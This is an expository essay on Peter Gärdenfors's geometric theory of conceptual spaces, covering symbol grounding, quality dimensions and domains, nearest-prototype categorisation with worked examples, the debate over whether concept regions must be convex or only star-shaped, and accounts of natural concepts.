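# Conceptual spaces: a geometric account of how sensory signals become symbols

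## Signals, symbols and the level proposed between them

The theory of conceptual spaces describes concepts geometrically. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University in Sweden, has worked on it since the late 1980s. In a conceptual space, an object is a point, the distance between two points represents how different the objects are, and a concept such as "red" or "apple" is a region. Researchers already had theories about the activity of sense organs, sensors and neural networks, and about words and logical formulas. Gärdenfors places this geometry between them, as a level above the first and below the second.

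A robot identifying an apple shows why a level between signals and symbols would be useful. Its camera produces millions of numbers per picture, and nearly all of them change when someone switches on a lamp. Its microphone adds thousands of air-pressure readings as a knife crunches into the apple. Pressure sensors in its gripper measure weight and firmness, and a probe measures sugar and acid to estimate sweetness and sourness. From all this, the robot produces the word "apple". A person produces the same word from signals in the retina, eardrum, skin and tongue, and would also use it for a green apple or half an apple on a plate. The four kinds of signal have different formats, no two apples produce the same numbers, and the word does not resemble an apple. The level between them needs a kind of representation that can connect the signals to the word.

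### Two older answers

When Gärdenfors began, cognitive science had two accounts of thinking. On the symbolic view, which dominated artificial intelligence for decades, thinking is the manipulation of symbols. For example, a program stores "x is an apple" and "apples are edible" and derives "x is edible". In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad set out the requirements for such a system in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Its tokens must have arbitrary shapes, explicit rules must combine them by shape alone, the rules must themselves be strings of tokens, and the whole system must be systematically interpretable. A thermostat doesn't qualify because, although it behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it contains no such rule that another rule could take apart and reuse. Meeting these requirements allows composition, meaning that a program can build any number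 of new sentences from a finite stock of symbols and draw valid conclusions from them. This is why the symbolic approach looks natural for grammar, logic and mathematics.

The other answer was connectionism, the study of artificial neural networks. A network has many simple units, each passing on a signal that depends on its inputs, and training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Networks are good at recognising patterns and controlling movement, which symbolic programs do badly, and they still work when the input is slightly noisy.

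In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations* (1997), Gärdenfors acknowledged the successes of both approaches and described what he thought each leaves out. His main objection to symbolic systems is that they start with their predicates (words for properties, such as "red") already in place. A learning system needs to form new predicates and adjust the meanings of existing ones. A symbolic system can combine "red" and "round" into "red and round", but it can't combine existing predicates to produce one for a property that has no symbol yet. It also has no good way to let the meaning of "apple" change gradually as it encounters more apples.

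Symbols also fail to capture similarity, because two symbols are either the same or different. The string "orange" is no nearer to "yellow" than to "blue". Gärdenfors quotes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who thought similarity was as basic as any notion but found something "logically repugnant" about it, because every attempt to express it in logical terms fails.

Gärdenfors traces two puzzles about induction to the fact that logic treats all predicates alike, while people do not. Carl Hempel pointed out that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe ought to count as evidence that all ravens are black. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain future date and found to be green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue,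 and logic alone gives no reason to expect the next one to be green. Something outside logic has to separate predicates that are fit for induction, such as "raven" and "green", from those that are not, such as "non-raven" and "grue".

Purely logical descriptions also face the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. When a robot lifts an apple, the apple keeps its colour and taste and the table keeps its shape, and the description has to include each of these facts or some way of inferring them. Gärdenfors suggests sorting information by kind, so that a change of place does not affect information about colour. He offers this only as a possible direction for a solution.

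He has two complaints about networks. The first is that they learn about similarity slowly, after a great deal of training. Engineers can speed up the learning by building structure into the network beforehand, but then, he says, they have added the missing level themselves. The second is that even when a network sorts its inputs correctly, its makers may be unable to tell what it has come to represent.

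The complaint about learning speed persists in *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024), which notes that a teenager at the end of high school understands 50,000 to 60,000 words, or nine or ten new ones a day throughout childhood. A child often needs only one example, while a system like ChatGPT needs billions to work satisfactorily. The comparison is a bit lopsided, because a child learning its ten-thousandth word has already spent years seeing and handling things, and a trained language model can also pick up an invented word from one sentence in its prompt. The question remains what a learner must already have in place for one example to suffice, and Gärdenfors' answer is a space with the right dimensions.

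### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad's paper named a worry that became one of Gärdenfors's main motives. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary would look up one string of characters and find more strings, never their meaning. This is very hard for a person who already speaks a language, though codebreakers have managed similar feats by using their first language and their knowledge of the world. It looks impossible for someone with no first language, and Harnad thinks a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position. Its symbols mean something to the programmer, but the problem is how their meaning could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

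Harnad drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules about the shapes of characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle aimed his criticism at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad's problem concerns only symbolic systems, and Harnad was hopeful of solving it. Symbolists typically argued that symbols get their meaning once somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad replied that finding the right way is more or less the whole problem of cognition.

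His own proposal had several layers. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what falls on the senses, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. They let a system tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, but not identify something as a horse, because icons blend endlessly into one another. For that, a system needs categorical representations, which keep only the invariant features that reliably separate horses from mules and everything else it might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features and attach the name "horse" to them. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in this way, the string "horse & stripes" defines "zebra", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight.

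Harnad's scheme is attractive but incomplete. Gärdenfors (2018) points out in *From Sensations to Concepts* that Harnad does not specify what the invariants are or how a system determines them, and only mentions that networks could pick them up. One can read the theory of conceptual spaces as an attempt to supply these missing details. In 1997 Gärdenfors wrote that conceptual spaces will solve the grounding problem, because symbols get their meaning from regions of a space. It is fair to ask whether a region gives a symbol meaning or itself needs a meaning, and a later section discusses this question.

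### Three levels of description

Gärdenfors distinguishes three levels. The subsymbolic level, which he also calls "subconceptual", consists of activity in receptors, sensors and networks. The symbolic level consists of words and formulas. The conceptual level lies between them and consists of geometric spaces. He considers the symbolic level too coarse, and the subsymbolic level too fine, for describing how concepts form.

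The three levels are descriptions of the same system. A brain or computer can be described as a network of units if we follow its fast activity, and as a conceptual space if we look at the slower regularities that emerge from that activity. Gärdenfors also puts the levels in a rough evolutionary order. For the simplest animals, only the network description makes sense. Mammals and birds form concepts, which he thinks the conceptual level models best. He finds clear cases of rule-governed symbolic thinking only in humans.

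The psychologist Stephen Palmer's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic representations helps explain the middle level. You can represent people's ages by the heights of rectangles or by numerals. If taller rectangles stand for older people, the representation is intrinsic, because the relation among the rectangles has the same structure as the relation among the people. Numerals are extrinsic, since you need a separate rule to read the order off the digits. A conceptual space is intrinsic because nearness in the space has the same structure as similarity among things.

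The word "vector" causes some confusion here, because the momentary state of a neural network is also a list of numbers and hence a point in a space. That space has as many dimensions as the network has units, a complicated measure of distance, and plenty of noise from the input. A conceptual space in Gärdenfors' sense has few dimensions, usually has a simple measure of distance, and leaves out the irrelevant information. Finding a network's state space is therefore not enough to find a conceptual space, because the state space must still be reduced.

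### Dimensions, domains and regions

Conceptual spaces are built from quality dimensions, which are respects in which things can be more or less alike, such as temperature, weight, brightness or pitch. Gärdenfors uses the word "dimension" literally, and each dimension has its own shape. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero, because it cannot be negative. Physicists treat time as a straight line, while some cultures treat it as a circle. Some dimensions, such as kinship, only sort things into separate classes, though counting steps along a family tree still gives a crude distance. If a space $S$ has the dimensions $D_1, \ldots, D_n$, an object in it is a vector $\langle d_1, \ldots, d_n \rangle$, with one value for each dimension.

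Colour is the usual example of a conceptual space. Hue is a circle running from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Saturation, the depth of a colour, is the distance from the grey centre, and brightness is a vertical axis from black to white.

The psychological dimension of pitch has more structure than a scale of frequencies from low to high. A natural tone contains a fundamental frequency, which usually determines its pitch, and higher frequencies called harmonics. Tones that share many harmonics sound similar, so a note most resembles its octave, then its fifth, then its fourth, although many other notes are closer to it in frequency. Listeners even hear the pitch of a fundamental that has been removed from a recording.

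The geometry of taste is less settled. In 1916 the psychologist Hans Henning arranged tastes on a tetrahedron with salt, sour, sweet and bitter at the corners. He thought that any taste mixes at most three of these, which leaves the inside of the tetrahedron empty. Other researchers count more than four basic tastes. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, concedes that the best model has yet to be found. He makes the weaker claim that taste has some geometry, since a walnut tastes more like a hazelnut than like popcorn.

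Conceptual spaces group dimensions into domains. Two dimensions are integral if nothing can have a value on one without having a value on the other, as with hue and brightness. Otherwise they are separable, as with hue and size. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Hue, saturation and brightness make up the colour domain, and height, width and depth make up ordinary space. Dimensions are grouped this way so that domains are independent of each other. For example, you can't infer an apple's temperature from its weight.

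Read literally, the verbal definition of "integral" covers hue and size, since anything with a hue also has a size, yet these are the standard example of a separable pair. Reaction times provide a better test, which Gärdenfors and Löhndorf (2013) describe in *What is a domain?*. Subjects see figures that are large or small and green or yellow, and report the size as fast as they can. The colour stays fixed in one condition and varies independently of size in the other. If the varying colour slows them down, they cannot ignore it, and the two dimensions count as integral. In a second test, the dimensions vary in step, so that each predicts the other. If people then answer faster than in the control condition, that is also a sign of integrality. Even with such tests, the boundaries of domains vary slightly between papers. Gärdenfors and Löhndorf put pitch and loudness together in a domain of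 tones, since every tone has both, whereas Gärdenfors' 2024 article treats pitch as a domain with a single dimension.

Gärdenfors defines a property as a region of a single domain, and a natural property as a convex region. A region is convex if it contains every point that lies between any two of its points. In ordinary flat space, this means that whenever $x$ and $y$ are in the region, so is $(1-t)x + ty$ for every $t$ from 0 to 1. A disc is convex, for example, but a crescent is not. If red is a natural property, every shade between two shades of red is also red. So no language should have a single word for "green or orange", which would cover two patches of colour with a gap between them. Because a property belongs to one domain, there should also be no simple adjective for "long and hot".

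Gärdenfors also uses convexity to answer Goodman. In the ordinary space of colours and times, green is convex and grue is not, so only green is fit for induction. This answer depends entirely on the choice of dimensions, because grue is convex in a space whose basic dimensions are grue and its mirror image "bleen". Convexity can rule out odd predicates only after something else, such as evolution or experience, has settled which dimensions a creature has.

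A concept, in the technical sense, is a combination of regions from several domains. "Apple" combines a region of colour space running from green through yellow to red, a roundish region of shape, a range of sizes and weights, a part of taste space between sweet and sour, and regions for texture and smell. The concept also includes correlations between domains, since redder apples tend to be riper and sweeter, and salience weights, which are numbers for how much each domain matters in a given context. Shape matters a great deal in "five apples in the bowl" but hardly at all in "two cups of apple", where the material matters most.

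The prototype of a category is its most typical instance, and in a conceptual space it is a central point in the category's region. It need not be a real thing. The prototypical bird, for example, has a general shape but probably no particular age. Prototypes can also be used to draw the regions, by assigning every point to the nearest prototype. The next section covers the geometry of this method.

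The robot would therefore arrive at "apple" in steps. Its sensors produce numbers, and some process turns the numbers into values on a handful of dimensions. The values fix a point in each domain, the points fall inside the regions that make up the concept, and the concept has a name. The process that turns numbers into values on dimensions is hard to specify. Gärdenfors wrote in 2004 that the main obstacle to applying his theory was how little anyone knew about the relevant dimensions. He said that almost all the successes had been with perceptual dimensions, and that even shape was understood only very sketchily. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026), which applies the theory to chess strategies, reports the same difficulty and finds it worst for abstract concepts, which can't be read off a sensor.

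### Where the idea comes from

Much of this predates Gärdenfors's work. The psychologist Roger Shepard argued that if people can grade the things in a domain by similarity, mathematical methods can extract a low-dimensional space from their judgements. The best known of these methods is multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of similarity judgements into a map where more similar things lie closer together. Psychologists have found many perceptual spaces this way.

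In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and a desk chair is a better example of a chair than a beanbag is. We would expect these differences if a concept is a convex region, since some points in the region lie nearer the middle than others. A list of necessary and sufficient conditions would not explain them, because every member meets all the conditions.

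Gärdenfors combined the two findings and based a theory of meaning on them. He applied conceptual spaces to music in 1988 and to induction in 1990. His most cited book, *Conceptual spaces* (2000), presents the theory as a bridge between the symbolic and connectionist approaches. A second book, *Geometry of meaning* (2014), extends it to nouns, adjectives, verbs and prepositions, and to how words combine. Others have since developed the framework more formally. For instance, *Y & X* (2026) presents a new logic that grew out of a search for logical tools to study convex regions as Gärdenfors defines them.

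### A theory of minds or a tool for builders

Gärdenfors has described the kind of theory conceptual spaces offers differently over the years. In 1997 he wrote that cognitive science has an explanatory goal, to understand how humans and other animals think, and a constructive goal, to build things that can solve cognitive tasks. He placed conceptual spaces on the constructive side, as a tool for building representations in artificial systems. The theory "should not primarily be seen as an empirical theory", he wrote, though he believed it also made some sense of what biologists know about brains. In his 2000 book he kept construction as the main application and added that the spaces can serve as an explanatory framework. In 2004 his primary aim was still constructive, but he described a "spiraling interaction" between the two uses, in which engineers borrow from biology and biologists get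 ideas about where to look from working machines. By 2024 his emphasis had moved to conceptual spaces as theoretical entities "hypothesized to mirror cognitive structures", and he stressed that his claims about word classes are open to empirical test.

The claim that minds use conceptual spaces is independent of the claim that engineers do well to build with them. A robot could work well with a geometry that no brain uses. Gärdenfors separates the psychological dimensions of human perception, which only measurements on people can establish, from the physical magnitudes that a robot's sensors deliver, such as the delay of a radar echo. People might also think in conceptual spaces even if engineers get further by training very large networks without defining a space.

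The evidence relevant to the claim about minds comes from people and animals. Similarity judgements and reaction times can show whether a few dimensions account for what people find alike, and colour words across many languages provide a test that the convexity condition could fail. Brain recordings are also relevant. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) lists experiments in which people learned to navigate spaces of sights and sounds, smells or social attributes, and showed "grid-like" activity in the entorhinal cortex, a region that helps animals keep track of where they are in a room. How much such results can settle depends on how strongly one reads the claim. In 1997 Gärdenfors did not require quality dimensions to have any immediate physical realisation, and on that reading a failure to find them in the brain would not refute the claim. If the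 claim is that the spaces mirror cognitive structures, such a failure would at least count against it.

The engineering claim depends on how well a system with a conceptual space performs against the alternatives. This means asking whether it learns a new category from fewer examples than a plain network does, and whether its makers can see why it called something an apple. A demonstration without a comparison is useful evidence that such a system can be built, but it doesn't give engineers a reason to prefer it.

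Trained neural networks are harder to place. If a network that nobody designed around conceptual spaces still arranges colours in a ring, that would suggest that the geometry is a good solution to the task, and might encourage an engineer to look for it or build it in. It would be weaker evidence about human minds, especially if the network learned from text, because people wrote the text and the network may have picked up the ring from their words.

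## How distances produce categories

In addition to dimensions and domains, a conceptual space needs a rule that divides it into categories, such as red and orange or apples and pears. Gärdenfors' nearest-prototype rule does this using only distances, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The rule also leads to the main formal dispute about the theory, over whether the resulting regions are convex and how much it matters if they aren't.

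### From differences to similarity

Within one domain, such as colour, distance is Euclidean. Two shades $x$ and $y$ differ by $|x_d - y_d|$ on each dimension $d$, and the distance between them is

$$d_E(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_d w_d\,|x_d-y_d|^2}$$

The number $w_d$ is the salience weight of dimension $d$. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary straight-line distance. A larger weight stretches its dimension, so the same difference adds more to the distance.

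Between domains, the distances simply add up. Geometers call this city-block (or Manhattan) distance, because someone walking through a grid of streets has to cover the east-west part and the north-south part separately. Suppose two apples differ by 3 in saturation, 4 in brightness and 2 in size, and ignore the weights. Their distance in colour is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and their total distance is $5+2=7$. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, write both rules as one formula, in which $\delta$ runs over the domains and each domain has a weight $w_\delta$ of its own:

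$$d(x,y)=\sum_{\delta} w_\delta \sqrt{\sum_{d\in\delta} w_d\,|x_d-y_d|^2}$$

Gärdenfors uses two rules because psychologists found that people's similarity ratings fit the Euclidean rule better for integral dimensions and the city-block rule better for separable ones. A pair of things that differ by 3 on each of two dimensions is about 4.2 apart by the Euclidean rule and 6 apart by the city-block rule. A pair that differ by 5 on one dimension and not at all on the other is 5 apart by both. The first pair is therefore more alike by the Euclidean rule, and the second by the city-block rule, so an experimenter can test which rule fits better by asking people which pair is more alike.

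Distance then has to become similarity. The usual formula, which goes back to Roger Shepard, is an exponential:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)=e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

The constant $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $c=1$, similarity is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2, and 0.05 at distance 3. Each additional unit of distance multiplies similarity by the same factor. The exact curve matters when we ask how typical something is of a category, or how confidently it belongs there. If we only want to know which category is nearest, any function that falls with distance gives the same answer.

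### A worked example

In Gärdenfors' account, a learner finds the prototype $p$ of a category by averaging the examples $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ it has met, so $p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$. The learner then assigns every point of the space to its nearest prototype. This divides the space into cells, which together form a Voronoi tessellation.

Suppose the robot with the sugar and acid probe has tasted nine fruits of three kinds and recorded each as a pair of numbers, sweetness first and sourness second. Kind A gave (1,1), (2,3) and (3,2), kind B gave (7,1), (8,3) and (9,2), and kind C gave (4,7), (5,9) and (6,8). The average for each kind is its prototype. The prototypes are (2,2), (8,2) and (5,8), so A is bland, B is sweet and C is sour. The robot then tastes a new fruit at (4,4). The squared distance to A's prototype is $(4-2)^2+(4-2)^2=8$, and the table gives the squared distances to the other two.

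| Kind | Prototype | Squared distance from (4,4) | With sweetness weighted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2,2) | 8 | 24 |
| B | (8,2) | 20 | 84 |
| C | (5,8) | 17 | 21 |

With equal weights, the new fruit is an A. The nine tastings also determine the kind of every other possible taste, including tastes that no fruit has. A's cell consists of the points with sweetness $x$ below 5 and $2x+4y$ below 27, where $y$ is sourness. In Gärdenfors's account, learning from few examples is possible because the geometry of the space supplies information that the examples lack.

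One example of each kind is enough for the method to divide the space, but these early divisions can misclassify fruit. If the robot had tasted only (1,1), (7,1) and (4,7), the squared distances from the new fruit would be 18, 18 and 9, and the robot would have called it a C. Further examples correct the categories gradually. If someone confirms that the new fruit is an A, A's prototype moves from (2,2) to (2.5,2.5) and the borders shift slightly. Gärdenfors had complained that symbolic systems have no good way to make such gradual corrections.

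The last column of the table shows the effect of context by multiplying the sweetness term by five, as might suit a jam maker who cares mostly about sugar. The fruit is now closer to C, at 21 against 24, because its sweetness of 4 is nearer to C's 5 than to A's 2. The prototypes stay in place, but the border between A and C tilts, and the fruit switches from A to C once the weight passes 4. Context seems to affect everyday categories in the same way. Douven and Gärdenfors, whose account of natural concepts is discussed below, mention that an avocado is a fruit to a biologist and a vegetable to a cook.

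Gärdenfors defines the salience of a domain as the degree of attention someone gives it, but the theory has no formula for deriving the weights from a situation. A modeller has to set them or fit them to data, and weights chosen after the fact can make a model look better than it is. But changing the weights can't produce every classification. In the example, no positive weights put the new fruit in B, because A's prototype is just as close in sourness and closer in sweetness.

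### Why the cells are convex

Under Euclidean distance, nearest-prototype cells are always convex, and the proof takes a few lines. A point $x$ is at least as close to prototype $p$ as to prototype $q$ if

$$|x-p|^2\le|x-q|^2$$

Multiplying out gives $|x|^2$ on both sides, which cancels, and leaves

$$2x\cdot(q-p)\le|q|^2-|p|^2$$

This condition is linear in $x$, so the points that satisfy it lie on one side of a straight border (in three dimensions, a flat plane). If two points satisfy it, so does every point on the line between them, because the left-hand side at any point between them is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. The region is therefore convex. A cell is the set of points that satisfy one such condition for each rival prototype, so it is an overlap of convex regions, which is always convex.

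The proof still holds with salience weights if every prototype uses the same ones, since they only rescale the axes. With another measure of distance, or with different weights for different prototypes, the squares in the proof no longer cancel and the border can bend.

The theory uses city-block distance between domains, and under that distance a prototype's cell may not be convex. If prototype P is at (0,0) and prototype Q is at (6,4), the point (4,0) is 4 from P and 6 from Q, and the point (0,8) is 8 from P and 10 from Q, so both belong to P. But the point halfway between them, (2,4), is 6 from P and only 4 from Q, so it belongs to Q. The most common argument for convexity therefore fails for any space that combines domains as Gärdenfors recommends.

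### Tall toddlers and star-shaped regions

Bechberger and Kühnberger, at Osnabrück University, found a further difficulty in the meaning of "between". A point $y$ can be defined as between $x$ and $z$ if going through $y$ adds no distance, so that $d(x,y)+d(y,z)=d(x,z)$. Under Euclidean distance, the points between $x$ and $z$ form the straight line from one to the other. Under city-block distance they fill a whole box, because in a street grid every route that never doubles back is equally short. The only regions that contain every point between any two of their points are then boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

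Boxes can't represent correlations between domains. Suppose the concept "child" has age and height as separate domains. It should include a two-year-old who is 0.9 metres tall and a thirteen-year-old who is 1.6 metres tall. A two-year-old who is 1.6 metres tall lies between them in city-block distance, so a convex concept must include this toddler too. The colour and sweetness of bananas raise the same problem, and Bechberger and Kühnberger expect similar problems with many other concepts.

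The example doesn't strictly contradict Gärdenfors' definition of a concept, which requires a convex region in each domain and information about how the regions correlate. The child's range of ages and range of heights are each convex. But Gärdenfors doesn't propose a concrete way to represent the correlations, and Bechberger and Kühnberger think a geometric theory of concepts should represent them geometrically.

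They considered using Euclidean distance everywhere, which would make a slanted ellipse of children convex. They decided against it, partly because domains would lose their main effect on distance, and partly because city-block distance fits people's ratings better when things differ in, for example, both size and brightness. Another option is to keep city-block distance for similarity but define "between" by straight lines. *Interacting Conceptual Spaces* (Bolt, Coecke and colleagues, 2016) rebuilds the theory in category theory (the mathematics of structures and the maps between them) and defines convexity by mixing points rather than by distance. Its convex regions can include a diagonal line, on which each value determines the other, but its model leaves out distance altogether.

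Bechberger and Kühnberger weaken convexity instead, requiring only that a concept's region be star-shaped. A region is star-shaped if it has a central point such that everything between that point and any other point in the region also lies in the region. They build each region from boxes that are convex under their combined distance and that all overlap in a common area. Any point in this overlap can serve as the centre, because it shares a box with every other point in the region, and that box contains everything between the two. The overlap serves as the concept's prototype.

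For "child", one box might cover ages 0 to 8 and heights from 0.5 to 1.3 metres, and another ages 6 to 14 and heights from 1.1 to 1.7 metres. The 1.6-metre toddler now falls outside. The fit is still rough, and extra boxes can't fully fix it, because any box that contains both a 0.5-metre newborn and a central child of seven who is 1.2 metres tall also contains a 1.2-metre newborn. Bechberger and Kühnberger acknowledge that their regions don't match the intuitive ellipses exactly and call them an improvement on rectangles, which seems fair.

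Concepts seldom have sharp edges, so they add a blur. If $S$ is the union of boxes, a point $x$ belongs to the concept to the degree

$$\mu(x)=\mu_0\cdot\max_{y\in S}e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the highest possible membership, usually 1. Inside the boxes membership is full, and outside it fades with distance from the nearest box, faster for a larger $c$.

The formalisation also covers operations on concepts. For example, the overlap of "green" and "banana" gives green bananas. Sometimes the result is not star-shaped, and in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) Bechberger and Kühnberger repair it by stretching each box until all of them reach a common midpoint. This makes the result star-shaped but adds points that the operation did not produce. They also measure how far one concept falls inside another, so that "apples are red" holds to the degree that the apple region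 lies within the red one.

*A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) implements these definitions in public Python code, with a toy space of fruits that has one dimension each for hue, roundness and sweetness. The code shows that the definitions are precise enough to compute with. Bechberger and Kühnberger don't claim that people's concepts are star-shaped, and they know of no psychological data that would support that claim.

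### Does anything require convexity?

José Hernández-Conde made a broader criticism in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2016). He argued that none of the reasons Gärdenfors had given for convexity makes it compulsory.

The most important reason was prototype theory. Gärdenfors had argued that convex regions lead us to expect prototype effects, and that prototypes lead us to expect convex regions. Hernández-Conde showed that prototypes guarantee only star-shaped regions. Suppose an object belongs to prototype P, and take any point on the way from the object to P. If another prototype Q were nearer to that point than P is, going from the object through that point to Q would be shorter than going to P. Q would then be nearer to the object than P is, which contradicts the assumption. So every point on the way to P also belongs to P. The proof works for both city-block and Euclidean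 distance, and with either meaning of "between", so nearest-prototype cells always have the shape Bechberger and Kühnberger require. Star-shaped regions also have a centre, so they account for typical and less typical members as well as convex regions do.

He found the other reasons no more compelling. Colours may well form convex regions, but that doesn't guarantee that categories outside perception do too. Gärdenfors had also appealed to a model by the linguist Gerhard Jäger, in which convex categories evolve because they help people communicate. Jäger's model assumes Euclidean distance, which guarantees that its categories will be convex.

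Hernández-Conde then questioned whether distance is Euclidean even within a domain. Euclidean and city-block distance are both cases of the formula $(\sum_i|x_i-y_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with $p=2$ for Euclidean and $p=1$ for city-block. In a 1972 experiment by Handel and Imai, the best fit for integral dimensions was $p=1.7$. This is closer to 2 than to 1, but Hernández-Conde shows that cells can already be non-convex at that value. The proof that cells are convex for every arrangement of prototypes needs $p$ to be exactly 2. The fitted value doesn't support that, but it is only weak evidence against it, since a noisy experiment could easily miss a true value of 2.

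Even with Euclidean distance, prototypes might not be weighted equally. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and very few foxes may be more likely to call an odd-looking fox a dog. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by $1+1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples behind it. With one fox and a hundred dogs, the factors are 2 and 1.01. If an animal is at distance 1.5 from the fox prototype and 2.5 from the dog prototype, its weighted distances are 3.0 and about 2.5, so it is classified as a dog. Because the prototypes have different weights, the squares in the proof no longer cancel. In his example with four prototypes, raising the weight of one from 1 to 1.15 is enough to make neighbouring regions non-convex.

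Hernández-Conde's remaining objections concern particular concepts. The outline of an apple is not convex, because it dips at the stalk. The colours of swans are not convex either, because swans are black or white and nothing in between. A very high formation counts as a mountain whatever its width, while a low and wide one may not. Gärdenfors describes the resulting region of heights and widths as roughly triangular, and Hernández-Conde asks why the sloping side of the triangle could not curve inwards.

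In his reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors said that Hernández-Conde had mistaken a prediction for a requirement. Convexity is meant to be falsifiable, and it gives the theory "most of its empirical content". He agreed that prototype theory alone yields only star-shaped regions, and that non-Euclidean distances may yield non-convex cells. He also denied being committed to Voronoi cells. Dimensions such as length and weight have no prototypes, yet "long" and "heavy" still name convex regions. He knew of no psychological data supporting the weighting rule in the dogs and foxes example.

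He also had good answers about apples. The claim is that the set of apple shapes is convex in a space of shapes, not that an apple is convex in physical space. Any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape, with its own dip. On swans, he replied that colour doesn't define them. A yellow bird that was otherwise like a swan would count as a swan, much as the black ones that European explorers found in Australia did.

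I think Gärdenfors is right that a prediction is none the worse for being open to refutation.

The reply does mean, however, that support for convexity has to come from measured categories, since the Voronoi argument is then only one possible explanation. Someone who finds a non-convex category can also question the choice of dimensions, or say that the domain causing the problem isn't relevant, as with the swan's colour. Either may be correct in a given case, but the prediction risks failure only if experimenters have fixed the space and the relevant domains before looking at the categories. Gärdenfors concedes that his claim about shapes is not directly testable until he specifies the structure of the shape domain. The structure of the colour domain is much better specified, and a later section covers whether colour words pass the test.

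### What convexity gives a learner

Gärdenfors also defended convexity on grounds of what he called cognitive economy, since convex regions put less strain on memory, learning and processing than arbitrary shapes do. Hernández-Conde objected that most of this economy comes from prototypes. A learner who stores only prototypes has little to remember and few distances to compute, whether or not the cells are convex.

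Convexity does let a learner infer much more from a few examples than star-shapedness would. If a concept is convex, everything between its known examples also belongs to it. In the fruit example, every taste inside the triangle with corners (1,1), (2,3) and (3,2) must therefore be an A. This triangle is the convex hull of the three examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. Classifying by the hull is also more cautious than using the nearest-prototype rule, since it leaves the new fruit at (4,4), which lies outside the triangle, undecided.

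In *Y & X*, Ji and Xiao study the logic of such hulls. They take a finite set of points, form the hull of every non-empty subset, and order the hulls by containment. Their logic Y consists of the formulas that hold in all such orderings. It is weaker than classical logic and stronger than intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. They connect Y with the view that learning a concept means getting to know its varied instances and the relations among them. If learning instead means finding the concept's boundary, they arrive at a different, already familiar logic.

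One of their results is that a formula called the Kreisel-Putnam axiom holds for a set of points exactly when none of them lies in the hull of the others. Three fruits at the corners of a triangle satisfy this condition. Adding a fourth at (2,2), A's prototype, breaks it because that point lies inside the triangle, which is the hull of the other three.

Ji and Xiao also proved that no finite list of axioms captures Y. For any fixed limit on the number of points, a computer can decide which formulas hold, and a person with a few dozen remembered examples falls under this case. Ji and Xiao conjecture that no procedure can do so for Y in general. They proved this for a family of closely related logics, using a 2026 result by AI that another logic, Medvedev's, is undecidable. These results qualify the idea that convex regions are simple to reason about, because the general laws of how the regions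 fit together are not easy to describe, even though each region is. The results don't bear on whether human concepts are convex.

### Natural concepts as good design

Convexity also has the opposite weakness of letting in too much. Douven and Gärdenfors point out in *What Are Natural Concepts?* that any flat cut through colour space leaves a convex region on each side. A dozen random cuts would produce only convex pieces, and hardly any of them would be a colour people would want a word for. So even if all natural concepts are convex, something else must separate them from the other convex regions.

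A prototype is the best example of a category, so it seems that the category has to exist first and that prototypes can't explain where it comes from. The averaging rule has the same problem, because in the fruit example somebody had already told the robot which fruits were A, B and C. Douven and Gärdenfors also consider whether the brain has built-in colour prototypes, but report that later vision research led scientists to reject the idea.

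Their own answer starts from how an engineer would design a system of concepts for a creature with limited memory and imperfect senses, which has to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, learn quickly and communicate with others. The concepts should be few enough to remember and informative enough to guide action. Each should have a prototype that represents its members well, the prototypes should be easy to tell apart, and the creature should be able to learn the whole system from a few examples. On this account, natural concepts are the cells of a space divided in the way that best meets these criteria.

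The standards conflict. More concepts carry more information but take up more memory, and the right balance depends on what a person does. A carpenter needs words for several kinds of hammer that most people can do without. Prototypes represent the members of their regions best when they are near the middle, but are easier to tell apart when they are near the outer surface of the space. Douven and Gärdenfors note that actual colour prototypes tend to lie near the surface.

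A 1972 study of vowels by Liljencrants and Lindblom shows how such an explanation can work. They treated possible vowels as points in a space of three sound frequencies and had a computer place a given number of vowels as far apart as possible. For systems of three to six vowels, the results matched those of real languages very well. For seven to twelve vowels, there were more errors. They suspected that ease of pronunciation also plays a part.

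For categories, the corresponding measure is well-formedness, which Regier, Kay and Khetarpal introduced in 2007. It rewards a division for keeping similar things together and different things apart:

$$W=\sum_{\text{same category}}\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)+\sum_{\text{different categories}}\bigl(1-\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)\bigr)$$

The sums run over pairs of things. A pair with similarity 0.9 adds 0.9 if the two share a category and only 0.1 if they don't. Regier and his colleagues searched for the divisions of colour space with the highest $W$ and compared them with the colour words of many languages. That comparison appears later, with the other colour data.

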